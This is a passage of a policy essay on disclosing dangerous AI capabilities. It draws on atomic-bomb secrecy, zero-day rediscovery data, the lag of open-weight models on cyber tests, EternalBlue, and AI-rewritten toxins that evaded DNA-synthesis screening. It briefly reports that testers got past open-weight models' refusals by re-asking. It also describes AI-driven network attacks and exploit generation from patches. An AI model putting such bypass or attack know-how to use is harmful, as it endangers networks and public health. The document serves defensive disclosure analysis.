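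Such news would have had less effect later, because leaders had found other uses for the bomb, such as ending the war with Japan quickly and strengthening their position against the Soviet Union. If companies or governments also find new reasons to keep racing, an AI evaluation that shows a rival is far behind will slow them only if it comes early.

### Bohr and the Franck Report

Bohr had tolerated Szilard's plan in 1939, but he thought science had to be open and above national disputes. In 1944 he urged Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. He thought the two countries might then treat the bomb as a common danger and avoid an arms race. Ord writes that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt but not Winston Churchill, the British prime minister. In September 1944 Roosevelt joined Churchill in rejecting disclosure.

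Bohr's plan would have revealed little, since Stalin already knew about the bomb, but Ord doubts it would have done much to prevent the Cold War. Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began his research but no longer did by the end. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway and might have taken the offer as a threat, because the Americans would have been telling him about a weapon he lacked.

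Holloway still believes that Truman should have told Stalin plainly about the bomb when they met at Potsdam in July 1945, as Truman's advisers had recommended. Truman said only that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive power. Stalin had read his spies' reports and could see what Truman was leaving out. The two governments then had no substantive discussion of the bomb until the summer of 1946. Telling a rival what it already knows can't speed up its research much, and might make it less suspicious.

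In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and chaired by the physicist James Franck, proposed revealing the bomb publicly. The Franck Report urged the government to demonstrate it in a desert or on a barren island before observers from many countries, instead of using it on Japan without warning. The report argued that neither secrecy nor control of uranium would prevent an arms race. It estimated that other nations would need three or four years to make up the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

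The Franck Report accepted that a demonstration would show everyone the bomb was possible. It predicted that a race would begin right after the first demonstration unless countries had already agreed on controls, and argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. A panel of four senior physicists, including Fermi and Oppenheimer, considered ways to demonstrate the bomb and reluctantly concluded that none would persuade Japan to surrender.

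### Hiroshima and the crash programme

In 1943 the Soviet project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. In May 1945 Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, requested 400 more people for the main laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

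Ord treats Hiroshima as evidence to other governments that a bomb was feasible. They had hesitated to spend heavily without knowing whether a bomb would take years or decades, and the attack removed that doubt. But Stalin had known for years that scientists thought a bomb was possible, and his spies had reported that the Americans would test one in July 1945. Holloway puts more weight on the shock of the destruction at Hiroshima. The spies had predicted an explosion equal to 5,000 tons of TNT, but the Hiroshima bomb was more than twice as powerful. Stalin also expected the Americans to use the bomb to pressure him after the war.

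A report that an AI system took over a test network would show only that the feat was possible. Hiroshima also destroyed a city and proved that the United States was willing to use the bomb, so the Soviet reaction was probably stronger than a rival's reaction to an AI evaluation would be. An actual AI attack that shut down a country's hospitals would be a closer comparison.

### The Smyth Report

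On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), a general account of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Smyth wrote that citizens could decide policy wisely only if they were informed. But "disclosure could be a form of control as well", writes the historian Alex Wellerstein in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, expected thousands of scientists to go home and talk, so he wanted a clear line between what they could and could not discuss. Anyone who disclosed more faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

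Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worked out a rule for what to include, which *Security Classification of Information* reproduces. Each item had to pass three tests:

1. It was important for understanding the project, or was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists already knew it, or could deduce or guess it from existing knowledge and the fact that the project had succeeded.
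3. It had no real bearing on making bombs, or about fifteen people in a good university laboratory could discover it within a year.

The second test accounts for how much the success itself had revealed. The third is a rough version of the Timing premise, because a secret that a small team could uncover within a year was worth little. An AI evaluator reviewing a draft report could likewise ask what rivals can infer once they know that the test succeeded, and how long a competent team would need to discover the rest.

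The Smyth Report described reactors, plutonium production and ways of enriching uranium, but left out implosion. Ord thinks it would have helped many countries a great deal, but gave the Soviet leadership little new information. They mainly used it to check their spies' reports. It may have been more useful to people lower down in the Soviet project, because Kurchatov could show the stolen documents to only a few colleagues, while anyone could read the published report.

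The first version mentioned reactor poisoning, a build-up of material that absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. American officials made the mistake of removing the sentence from the next version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the omission and realised that the problem was important. The sentence might have attracted less attention if the officials had left it in.

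In 1946 Congress wrote strict secrecy into law. Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013) records that the maximum penalty for misusing the protected information, or spying to obtain it, was death. By then the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the implosion bomb.

### What brought the Soviet test forward

Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Richard Rhodes, whose histories of the bomb Ord draws on, estimates two, mainly because Moscow learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. Not all of that 29-month lead can have shortened the path to the first Soviet test, because Kurchatov had few people and little uranium for most of that time. The stolen design also helped, since the first Soviet bomb essentially copied it.

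Rhodes's estimate also assumes that, without spies, the Soviet Union would have learned about plutonium at the end of the war, when the Smyth Report appeared. Because spies had already passed on information, the report may have saved the Soviet Union a few months at most, but it could have saved much more time if there had been no spies.

There is no comparable estimate of Hiroshima's effect on the Soviet programme. It probably mattered more than the Smyth Report and perhaps more than the spying, since the request of May 1945 was for hundreds of people and the programme soon had hundreds of thousands. A project that stayed small could have made little use of most of the stolen information.

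Soviet scientists also found about 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, which Kurchatov thought had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. If he was right, the uranium may have saved about as much time as the lower estimate for all the spying. Even with the American design, the Soviet Union missed its original target of 1947 by two years. Its first plutonium-producing reactor had to close for a year, and it produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

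### Truman announces the hydrogen bomb

The clearest case of a public announcement setting off a Soviet programme came just after the test. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended developing a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, but Beria did nothing until Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would develop one. As soon as American newspapers carried the news, Beria asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February.

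Beria already had information from Fuchs about American work on the hydrogen bomb, like the minister in the earlier example who ignores a memorandum but acts on a newspaper story. But Beria had also been busy with the first Soviet atomic test, and might have turned to the hydrogen bomb soon anyway. Truman had also announced a decision to build the weapon, which was more threatening than news that one might be possible.

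Soviet secrecy had contributed to the American decision. The United States knew nothing about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before its first test in 1953, and Holloway describes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* how supporters of the hydrogen bomb argued that the Soviet Union might be ahead. American publicity then hastened the Soviet response.

Fuchs's information on the hydrogen bomb was also less valuable than it looked. It described an early American design that did not work, and Soviet scientists spent years trying to develop it before giving up in 1954. A rival could waste money in the same way if it steals an AI developer's plans before the developer has found out which ones fail.

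### Uranium and computing power

Knowing how to build a bomb was only a small part of the task. Los Alamos and other research and development took about 8% of the Manhattan Project's budget, while the two sites that made the uranium-235 and plutonium took about 80%. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would find enough uranium, a problem that the documents Fuchs copied could not solve.

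Computing power has a similar role for a company or country that wants to train a leading AI model from scratch. Training one takes very large numbers of advanced chips, which few factories can make and which governments can try to keep from rivals. A rival that is short of chips will still be short of them after learning that a capability exists, or even after reading a full account of the training method, so in this respect Conversion should be slow.

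Stealing an AI model's weights gives a thief more than stealing the atomic bomb's design did. A spy who copied the complete design still needed plutonium, but someone who copies the weights gets the product of all the computing that went into the model. Each bomb also used up its own plutonium or uranium, whereas one set of weights can run on any number of machines.

Businesses also buy chips for ordinary commercial reasons, so a large technology company that reads about a dangerous capability may already own enough computing power to pursue it. In 1945, by contrast, nobody had stockpiled plutonium for other purposes. Such a company would mainly lack knowledge, so an announcement that reveals the method could help it more than the Smyth Report helped the Soviet Union.

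The uranium shortage did not last either. Groves tried to corner the world's supply, and by the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the high-grade ore. Once Stalin made uranium a priority, prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. Small teams later built centrifuges that enriched uranium about 50 times as efficiently as the other methods. A chip shortage could likewise slow a rival for some years, but a government that reacted to an AI finding as Stalin did to Hiroshima would start building chip factories.

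## How long a dangerous capability stays secret

A shortage of chips can hold a rival back, and so can not knowing about the capability. To judge how much time an announcement would save a rival, the finder has to estimate both how long the rival would otherwise have gone without knowing about the capability and how long it would have taken to develop it without hearing anything.

Suppose that, if nobody announces a capability, a rival will learn of it in 12 months. Once the rival knows, it can copy the capability in 3 months because it knows where to concentrate its effort. Its existing research would produce the same capability in 5 months anyway. The rival therefore succeeds in month 5 if the finder stays silent and in month 3 if the finder announces today. The announcement gives the rival the news a year early but speeds it up by only two months.

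In general, let L be the time until the rival would learn of the capability, W the work it needs once it knows, and R the time its existing research needs. The acceleration is then

min(L + W, R) − min(W, R)

An announcement can't bring a rival's success forward by more than L, the time until the rival would otherwise hear the news, or by more than R, the time until its own research would succeed. If either is a month, the announcement brings the rival's success forward by a month at most. Evidence about leaks helps to estimate L, and evidence about independent discovery and about how fast developers catch up helps to estimate R.

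### Leaks between firms

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly information reached their rivals. On average, rivals knew about a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year. The first period presumably starts at the decision and the second at the new product or process, so rivals could still have learned of the decision first.

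Ideas take longer to show up in a rival's own work. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* counted citations and found that science took 3.3 years to spread from one firm to another, and technology 4.8 years. A citation appears only after the rival has done and published its own research, so these figures include part of W as well as L.

Mansfield studied industrial firms forty years ago, and AI companies may leak faster or slower. Writing for the AI Futures Project in 2025, Kokotajlo guessed, without giving data, that developers typically announce a leading capability three to nine months after it first exists. If he is right, and if rivals would otherwise find out after 12 to 18 months, as Mansfield's figures suggest, a typical announcement brings the news forward by roughly 3 to 15 months. For the Chinese government, which Kokotajlo expects to see through any secrecy, the difference would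 be much smaller.

### Finding the same software flaw twice

Software security offers better data on independent discovery, because researchers can often tell when each party found a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Intelligence agencies keep some zero-days secret and use them to break into foreign computers. The US government uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which ones to keep secret and which to report to the maker. If someone else is likely to find the same flaw soon, keeping it secret gains the government little time and leaves its own citizens exposed.

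RAND's Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied 207 software flaws that a private research group had collected over 14 years. The flaws stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years. CyberScoop reported that outsiders had found 0.87% of a given stock after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. If outsiders had found 5.7% of the remaining flaws each year, they would have found 56% after 14 years, which suggests that the flaws that lasted longest were harder to find.

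How long each flaw lasted varied widely around the average. According to The Intercept (2017), about a quarter of the flaws lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted ten years or more. The RAND researchers found no pattern that explained the difference. Severe flaws did not disappear any sooner than minor ones, so an agency could not use a flaw's severity to predict how long it would last.

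These numbers support secrecy. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argued that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose a flaw.

A larger study published the same year, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), found much more rediscovery. It examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of them serious, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it to the maker. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Within three months of the first report, someone else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, which are 11 and 23 times RAND's 90-day rate.

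Some press reports give higher numbers from the first version of this study. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. Herr and colleagues later found that some apparent duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automated testing software, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Their corrections lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points each.

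### Why the estimates differ

The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND's came from a group that supplied flaws for use in attacks, and Ablon and Bogart thought they resembled what a sophisticated government might hold. People had reported the flaws in the larger study to the software makers, and these flaws probably included many that were easier to find. Herr and colleagues also obtained figures from Bugcrowd, a company that connects software makers with independent researchers. Those researchers reported the same flaw more than once in 16.9% of the most severe cases and 28.1% of cases in the next most severe category.

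The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart measured how often a flaw in a private collection became publicly known, while Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties reported the same flaw. Neither method can detect when a foreign agency finds a flaw and keeps it secret, so both may understate the risk that worries governments most.

Herr and colleagues could detect a second discovery of a flaw only if it came before the software's maker released a fix, because people had little reason to report the flaw afterwards. Makers that took longer to release fixes left more time for duplicate reports, which may have raised their rates of duplicate discovery. OpenSSL sometimes fixed flaws within about a week. Its records were also incomplete. In 2014, a Google researcher and a Finnish company independently found Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw that had gone unnoticed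 for years, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credited only the Google researcher.

Some rediscoveries in the larger study may not have been independent. Herr and colleagues mention two well-known researchers who had reported flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner. Anyone following their work would have expected the scanner to have more. Publicity may therefore have prompted some of the rediscoveries, much as learning that something is feasible might lead AI developers to try it after neglecting it.

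A dangerous AI capability is probably easier to rediscover than a flaw in RAND's collection. Leading developers train similar models by similar methods and test them for many of the same abilities, and Herr and colleagues note that parties using the same search tools are more likely to find the same flaw. A rival developer also doesn't have to find the same thing, since any model that can break into networks will do, however it was trained. On the other hand, only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, whereas millions of people can examine a web browser. The software rates therefore can't provide a figure for AI, but they do show that a secret can last much longer when its holder looks where others don't.

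### How far behind the open-weight models are

Comparing open-weight and closed models gives a more direct estimate of how long only a few companies have a capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. On average, the open-weight models were four months behind.

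Epoch's test was lenient, because it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamples. If the model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. Epoch also warns that its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve the public scores. Leading companies also do not always release their best models.

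AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed models on attacking computer systems. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On the 32-step network attack that AISI also used to test Claude Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that had not been among the leaders.

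Newer results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* fall at the upper end of AISI's range. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber abilities, was 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. A test of reasoning about furniture assembly, published in September, showed a lag of about 7 months.

| What the test measured | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
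|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Cyber abilities (AISI) | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber abilities (AISI) | Models tested by July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber abilities (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
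| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |

AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the figures for July and October do not show that the lag in cyber abilities has grown. AISI also says that its results support no conclusions about other abilities, so a developer that finds its model can help design a pathogen can't assume that open-weight models will match it in seven months. The results also don't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when it appeared, but was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

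These lags may understate R, the time a rival would need if nobody told it anything. The developers of open-weight models could read the closed developers' announcements, use the released models and, if Anthropic's accusations are correct, train on millions of those models' answers. The lags show how long exclusivity lasts when companies publicize and release their models as they do now, and are a weaker guide to how long it would last if a company kept a capability entirely to itself.

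They also measure from the closed model's release. If Kokotajlo's guess is right, the capability had already existed for three to nine months by then. Adding AISI's four to seven months gives 7 to 16 months between the capability's first appearance and its release in an open-weight model. The open-weight developer would have had the capability somewhat earlier, because it also tests its model before release.

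The closest rivals need much less time. The two models that made such large jumps in April 2026 came from competing companies, so news of one model's abilities could hardly have sped up the other's arrival by more than a few weeks. A criminal group that can't train a model has to wait until someone publishes one or it can steal one. For such a group, R is the open-weight lag, which an announcement can shorten only if it changes open-weight developers' plans.

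### The number of people who know

How soon a rival hears of an unannounced finding depends partly on how many people know about it. If each of n people leaks with probability p in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak within the year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any given year, and so would keep it for a thousand years on average. The chance of a leak in the first year is 4.9% if 50 people know the secret and 63% if 1,000 do.

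| People who know | Leak within 3 months | Within 1 year | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2% | 4.9% | 14% |
| 230 | 5.6% | 21% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 63% | 95% |

Nobody has measured p, the chance that a given person leaks in a year, for AI companies or the agencies that oversee them, and the results depend heavily on it. If p were 1%, the chance that at least one of 50 people leaked that year would be about 40%.

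Some people are also more likely to leak than others. If a contractor with a 5% yearly chance of leaking joined the group of 50, the group's yearly risk would nearly double, from 4.9% to 9.6%, as much as if another 51 careful employees had joined. An outside contractor was among those who gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Soviet espionage in the 1940s depended on a few well-placed people in a very large project.

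Assuming independence is also a simplification, because if one computer system holds everyone's copy of a report, a single break-in exposes it however discreet the staff are. Sometimes a theft also reveals more than rivals would have discovered by themselves. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools it had taken from the US National Security Agency. Herr and colleagues count five serious flaws in the leaked material, only one of which others had already discovered and used. Five flaws are too few to give a reliable rate, but the other four might have stayed secret much longer without the theft. One of the leaked flaws made the WannaCry worm possible.

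An evaluator who reports a finding in confidence therefore has to consider where the report will go next. Suppose 50 people at one government institute know of it, and the institute tells nine foreign partners, each of which shows it to 20 staff. Now 230 people know, and the chance of a leak within a year has risen from 4.9% to 21%.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that a leak becomes more likely as information passes to more parties in the international network of AI safety institutes. Thurnherr also argues that leaked test results could steer rivals towards research they would not have thought promising. An estimate of how useful a model would be for a particular crime might give someone a reason to seek access to the model. Thurnherr cites no case in which an institute leaked a finding.

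The paper recommends freely sharing some information, such as evaluation standards and definitions of what counts as an AI incident. But by default, the British and American institutes would withhold pre-release test results from the network until the model was out, then decide case by case whether to share them, depending on how detailed they were. The results become less sensitive once the model is public and competitors can run their own tests.

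Thurnherr points out that if an institute shares companies' secrets too widely, they may stop giving it information that the law doesn't require them to disclose. A leaked finding from one confidential report could then keep the government from getting the next.

Developers can lower the risk by telling fewer people. Kokotajlo expects companies to confine their most advanced systems to small internal groups and to need fewer researchers as AI does more of the work. That would reduce n, though spies would still try to infiltrate the remaining groups.

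When a secret leaks, rivals may learn it before defenders do. A spy who learns that a model can break into networks will tell his own government, but not the hospitals and water companies whose networks are at risk. For them, a leak like this is worse than a public announcement on the same day.

### What a few months are worth

Even a delay of a few months is useful if defenders act during it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The safeguards on the two Chinese models did little to stop AISI's testers, who generally got past V4-Pro's refusals by asking again. The models were also cheaper to run. One full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with the older closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with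 V4-Pro.

Fixing software while a dangerous capability is still secret can also end the secrecy. Epoch AI reported in late October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. An attacker could find the flaws by comparing the old and new code. If a confidential warning about an AI model leads software makers to publish a burst of urgent fixes, some attackers will work out what the warning said.

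The method behind a capability may stay secret longer than the fact that it exists. The method is harder to pass on because it may fill many documents and depend on skills that nobody has written down, while the fact fits in a sentence. Fewer people need to know the method, too. If 1,000 people know that a model can take over a network, only 50 know how the company trained it, and each person has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking what they know, then the chance of a leak within a year is 63% for the fact and 4.9% for the method.

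That advantage is smallest against a rival like DeepSeek, which matched o1 without OpenAI's training recipe. A smaller developer that had heard the same news but had no comparable research under way might have needed either years or the recipe to match o1.

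## What defenders gain from warning

Defenders gain little from a lead of a few months over attackers unless they know they have it. A warning lets them use that time, but it may also reach attackers. A warning helps when defenders can act on it faster than attackers, and does harm when no fix exists or fixes spread slowly.

Suppose attackers will be able to break into hospital networks with AI in six months if nobody announces the capability, and in five months if somebody does. The hospitals need four months to repair their systems. After an announcement, they finish a month before the attackers are ready. Without one, they start work only when the attacks begin in month six, and remain exposed until month ten.

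Now suppose repairs take ten months. After an announcement, the hospitals are exposed from month five to month ten. Silence is still worse, because the hospitals start repairs in month six and finish in month sixteen. A private warning that reached every hospital and never leaked would work best, leaving them exposed only from month six to month ten.

| Who hears the warning | Attackers ready | Exposure if repairs take 4 months | Exposure if repairs take 10 months |
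|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 6 | 4 months | 10 months |
| Defenders only | Month 6 | None | 4 months |
| Everyone | Month 5 | None | 5 months |

Slow repairs alone don't make silence the best choice in this example, but publicity might also attract more attackers. If one gang would have attacked anyway and the announcement brings in two others, the hospitals face three gangs for five months instead of one gang for ten, which could easily be worse. If repairs took four months, they would be finished before the extra gangs arrived. If no repair is possible, the announcement only brings the attacks forward by a month.

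### Attacks before and after disclosure

Software security researchers have measured both sides of this trade-off. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. Their records listed the programs downloaded since February 2008 by 11 million Windows computers running Symantec security software. For each malicious file that Symantec had since linked to a known flaw, they checked whether any computer had downloaded it before the flaw became public.

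One study found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had known were used that way. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and one lasted 30 months. For 15 of the flaws, the secret attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

This comparison is rough because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. Antivirus companies usually learn to recognise an attack only once the flaw is public, and a detected attack has often failed. So a 100,000-fold rise in attacks does not mean an equal rise in break-ins.

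The victims also differ. Before disclosure, attackers mostly used these flaws against a few chosen targets, who had almost no defence. Afterwards, they attacked anyone who had not yet updated. Withholding a flaw therefore protects many people from possible future attacks, but leaves a few exposed to attacks that may already be under way.

Defenders have little time once a flaw is public. Of the flaws that attackers eventually used in malicious files, 42% were in use within 30 days of disclosure. Some attacks come before disclosure. In 2011, attackers sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the disclosure of a flaw used against the security company RSA. Bilge and Dumitras suggest the attackers were trying to get as much use from the attack as they could before it stopped working.

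Publicity also puts pressure on software makers to release repairs, known as patches. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied how long makers took to do this, using data partly from the CERT Coordination Center, an American clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. At any given moment, a maker that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. If that ratio stayed constant, a maker that would take 100 days on average to patch a secret flaw would take about 40 to patch a public one.

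Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full disclosure, in which the finder of a security flaw publishes it at once, with limited disclosure, in which the maker hears first. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner, and attacks then spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, but the total number of attacks did not change. The effect was larger when researchers were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff.

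The findings on attacks support keeping a flaw from the public, though not from the maker, until a patch is ready. But Arora and colleagues' result suggests that makers would take longer to write patches if they never expected publication, so the threat of publication has some value even if the finder would rather not carry it out.

Researchers still disagree about whether disclosure helps overall. Bilge and Dumitras cite one study that concluded disclosure makes software more secure and another that could not find equally strong evidence. They blame the disagreement on a lack of data about real attacks and call for studies of how quickly people install patches after disclosure.

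### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a flaw in Windows secret for years, reportedly more than five. It built a tool, EternalBlue, that used the flaw to take over computers across a network without anyone having to click on anything. The Shadow Brokers took this tool and others from the agency.

After discovering the theft, the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a worm that locked victims' files and demanded payment. The American and British governments later linked the attackers to North Korea. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts.

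The confidential warning let Microsoft release the patch a month before the tool became public and 59 days before the worm. But most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, and their owners hadn't installed the patch available for it. In late June, another damaging attack, NotPetya, spread partly through the same flaw.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical in its March notice but did not say that thieves had a finished tool for exploiting it. Saying so might have persuaded some hospitals to patch sooner. It would also have drawn attackers' attention to the flaw, but they could already have learned a good deal about it by studying the patch.

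The case complicates the arguments for both silence and private warnings. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, owners would have had years to update their systems. But the agency would have lost a useful means of spying, whose value is hard for outsiders to judge because the agency keeps its successes secret.

### How coordinated disclosure works

The details of coordinated disclosure vary, but the usual order for a software flaw is as follows.

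1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. If several companies' products share the flaw, or the maker does not answer, the finder can bring in a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center, which contacts everyone who has to write a patch.
3. The finder or the coordinator sets a date for publication. The CERT Coordination Center normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90.
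4. The maker writes and tests the patch.
5. The maker releases the patch and announces the flaw. The finder often holds back the technical details a little longer, so that users have time to update.

If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder can publish anyway. The maker may ask for more time, and a coordinator can mediate, but in practice whoever holds the information and is free to publish it decides. Finders often shorten the deadline if they learn that attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then protects them.

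This procedure works best when the maker can identify the fault, has a reason to fix it, and can send the fix to every user. A small group of AI researchers and biologists recently found a dangerous capability, and their case came fairly close to meeting these conditions.

### Toxins that passed the screening software

Biologists can order custom-made DNA from companies, many of which use software to check whether an order could produce a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. The software traditionally looked for sequences that closely resembled known ones. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to rewrite the sequence of the toxin ricin while trying to preserve the structure that makes it work. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence.

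The screening software missed most of the rewritten versions. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), Jake Beal tested one of the programs, made by his company, RTX BBN Technologies, on 10,000 altered versions of a toxin, and it caught almost none. At a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised Horvitz not to distribute his paper on the experiment.

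Horvitz and Wittmann then had to decide whom they could tell. They consulted Microsoft's security staff and borrowed the procedure for software flaws. The team reasoned that anyone with the skill and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be told. As Beal put it, there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them". The Smyth Report had applied a similar test in 1945 to what could be published about the atomic bomb.

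For ten months, the group worked in confidence with DNA companies, screening software makers and biosecurity organisations. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the group published nothing until the patches were in wide use. The results appeared in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Horvitz and ten colleagues.

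By then the team had generated roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one screening program flagged only about 23% of the altered toxins before the patches, and that average detection was 72% after most of the software makers had issued upgrades. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier account by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives a final average of 97%, but only for the designs that computer predictions rated more likely to work like the original protein.

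The 97% figure is more useful for security, since a design that doesn't work is harmless even if it gets through. But subtracting 23 from 97 would exaggerate the improvement, because the 23% figure comes from one program and a wider set of designs. Some programs also did better than others from the start. Nobody made any of the proteins, so the true number of dangerous designs is unknown.

Some experts the team consulted wanted it to publish everything so that others could check and extend the work, while others wanted it to hold more back. *Science* rejected the first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. The journal accepted a later version, for which a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, controls the sensitive data and code. Researchers who want them must say who they are and what they intend to do. A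 committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that can forbid them to share the material. Microsoft endowed the nonprofit to run the system permanently.

The team later tested whether someone could avoid detection by ordering the rewritten genes in pieces (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). They found that two of the four patched programs still worked well on short fragments. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. The team concludes that the patched programs work against the AI design tools now in wide use, but warns that a future tool able to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones would defeat this kind of screening.

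Private warning suited this case. A handful of organisations wrote the screening programs, and they had strong reasons to repair them and could do so in months. The AI tools were already freely available, so the team was mainly keeping an idea from people who could have acted on it. A leak would have created an attention hazard by alerting those people to the idea, but it could not have given them access to any new model.

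Even so, the patches protected only the companies that screen their orders, and a malicious customer could look for a supplier that doesn't. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reported in 2024 that no country legally required screening and that the main industry group, whose members screen voluntarily, represented a majority of the world market. Adoption is still limited, partly because of the cost, according to *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*.

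GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* asks the US Congress to close that gap. To persuade politicians, its signatories need evidence they can discuss openly. The confidential phase of the project could improve the software but do little to get the remaining companies to use it.

### A warning system for AI capabilities

An evaluator who finds a dangerous capability may not know which officials or companies could respond. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed a standing system to solve that problem, after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, universities and other organisations.

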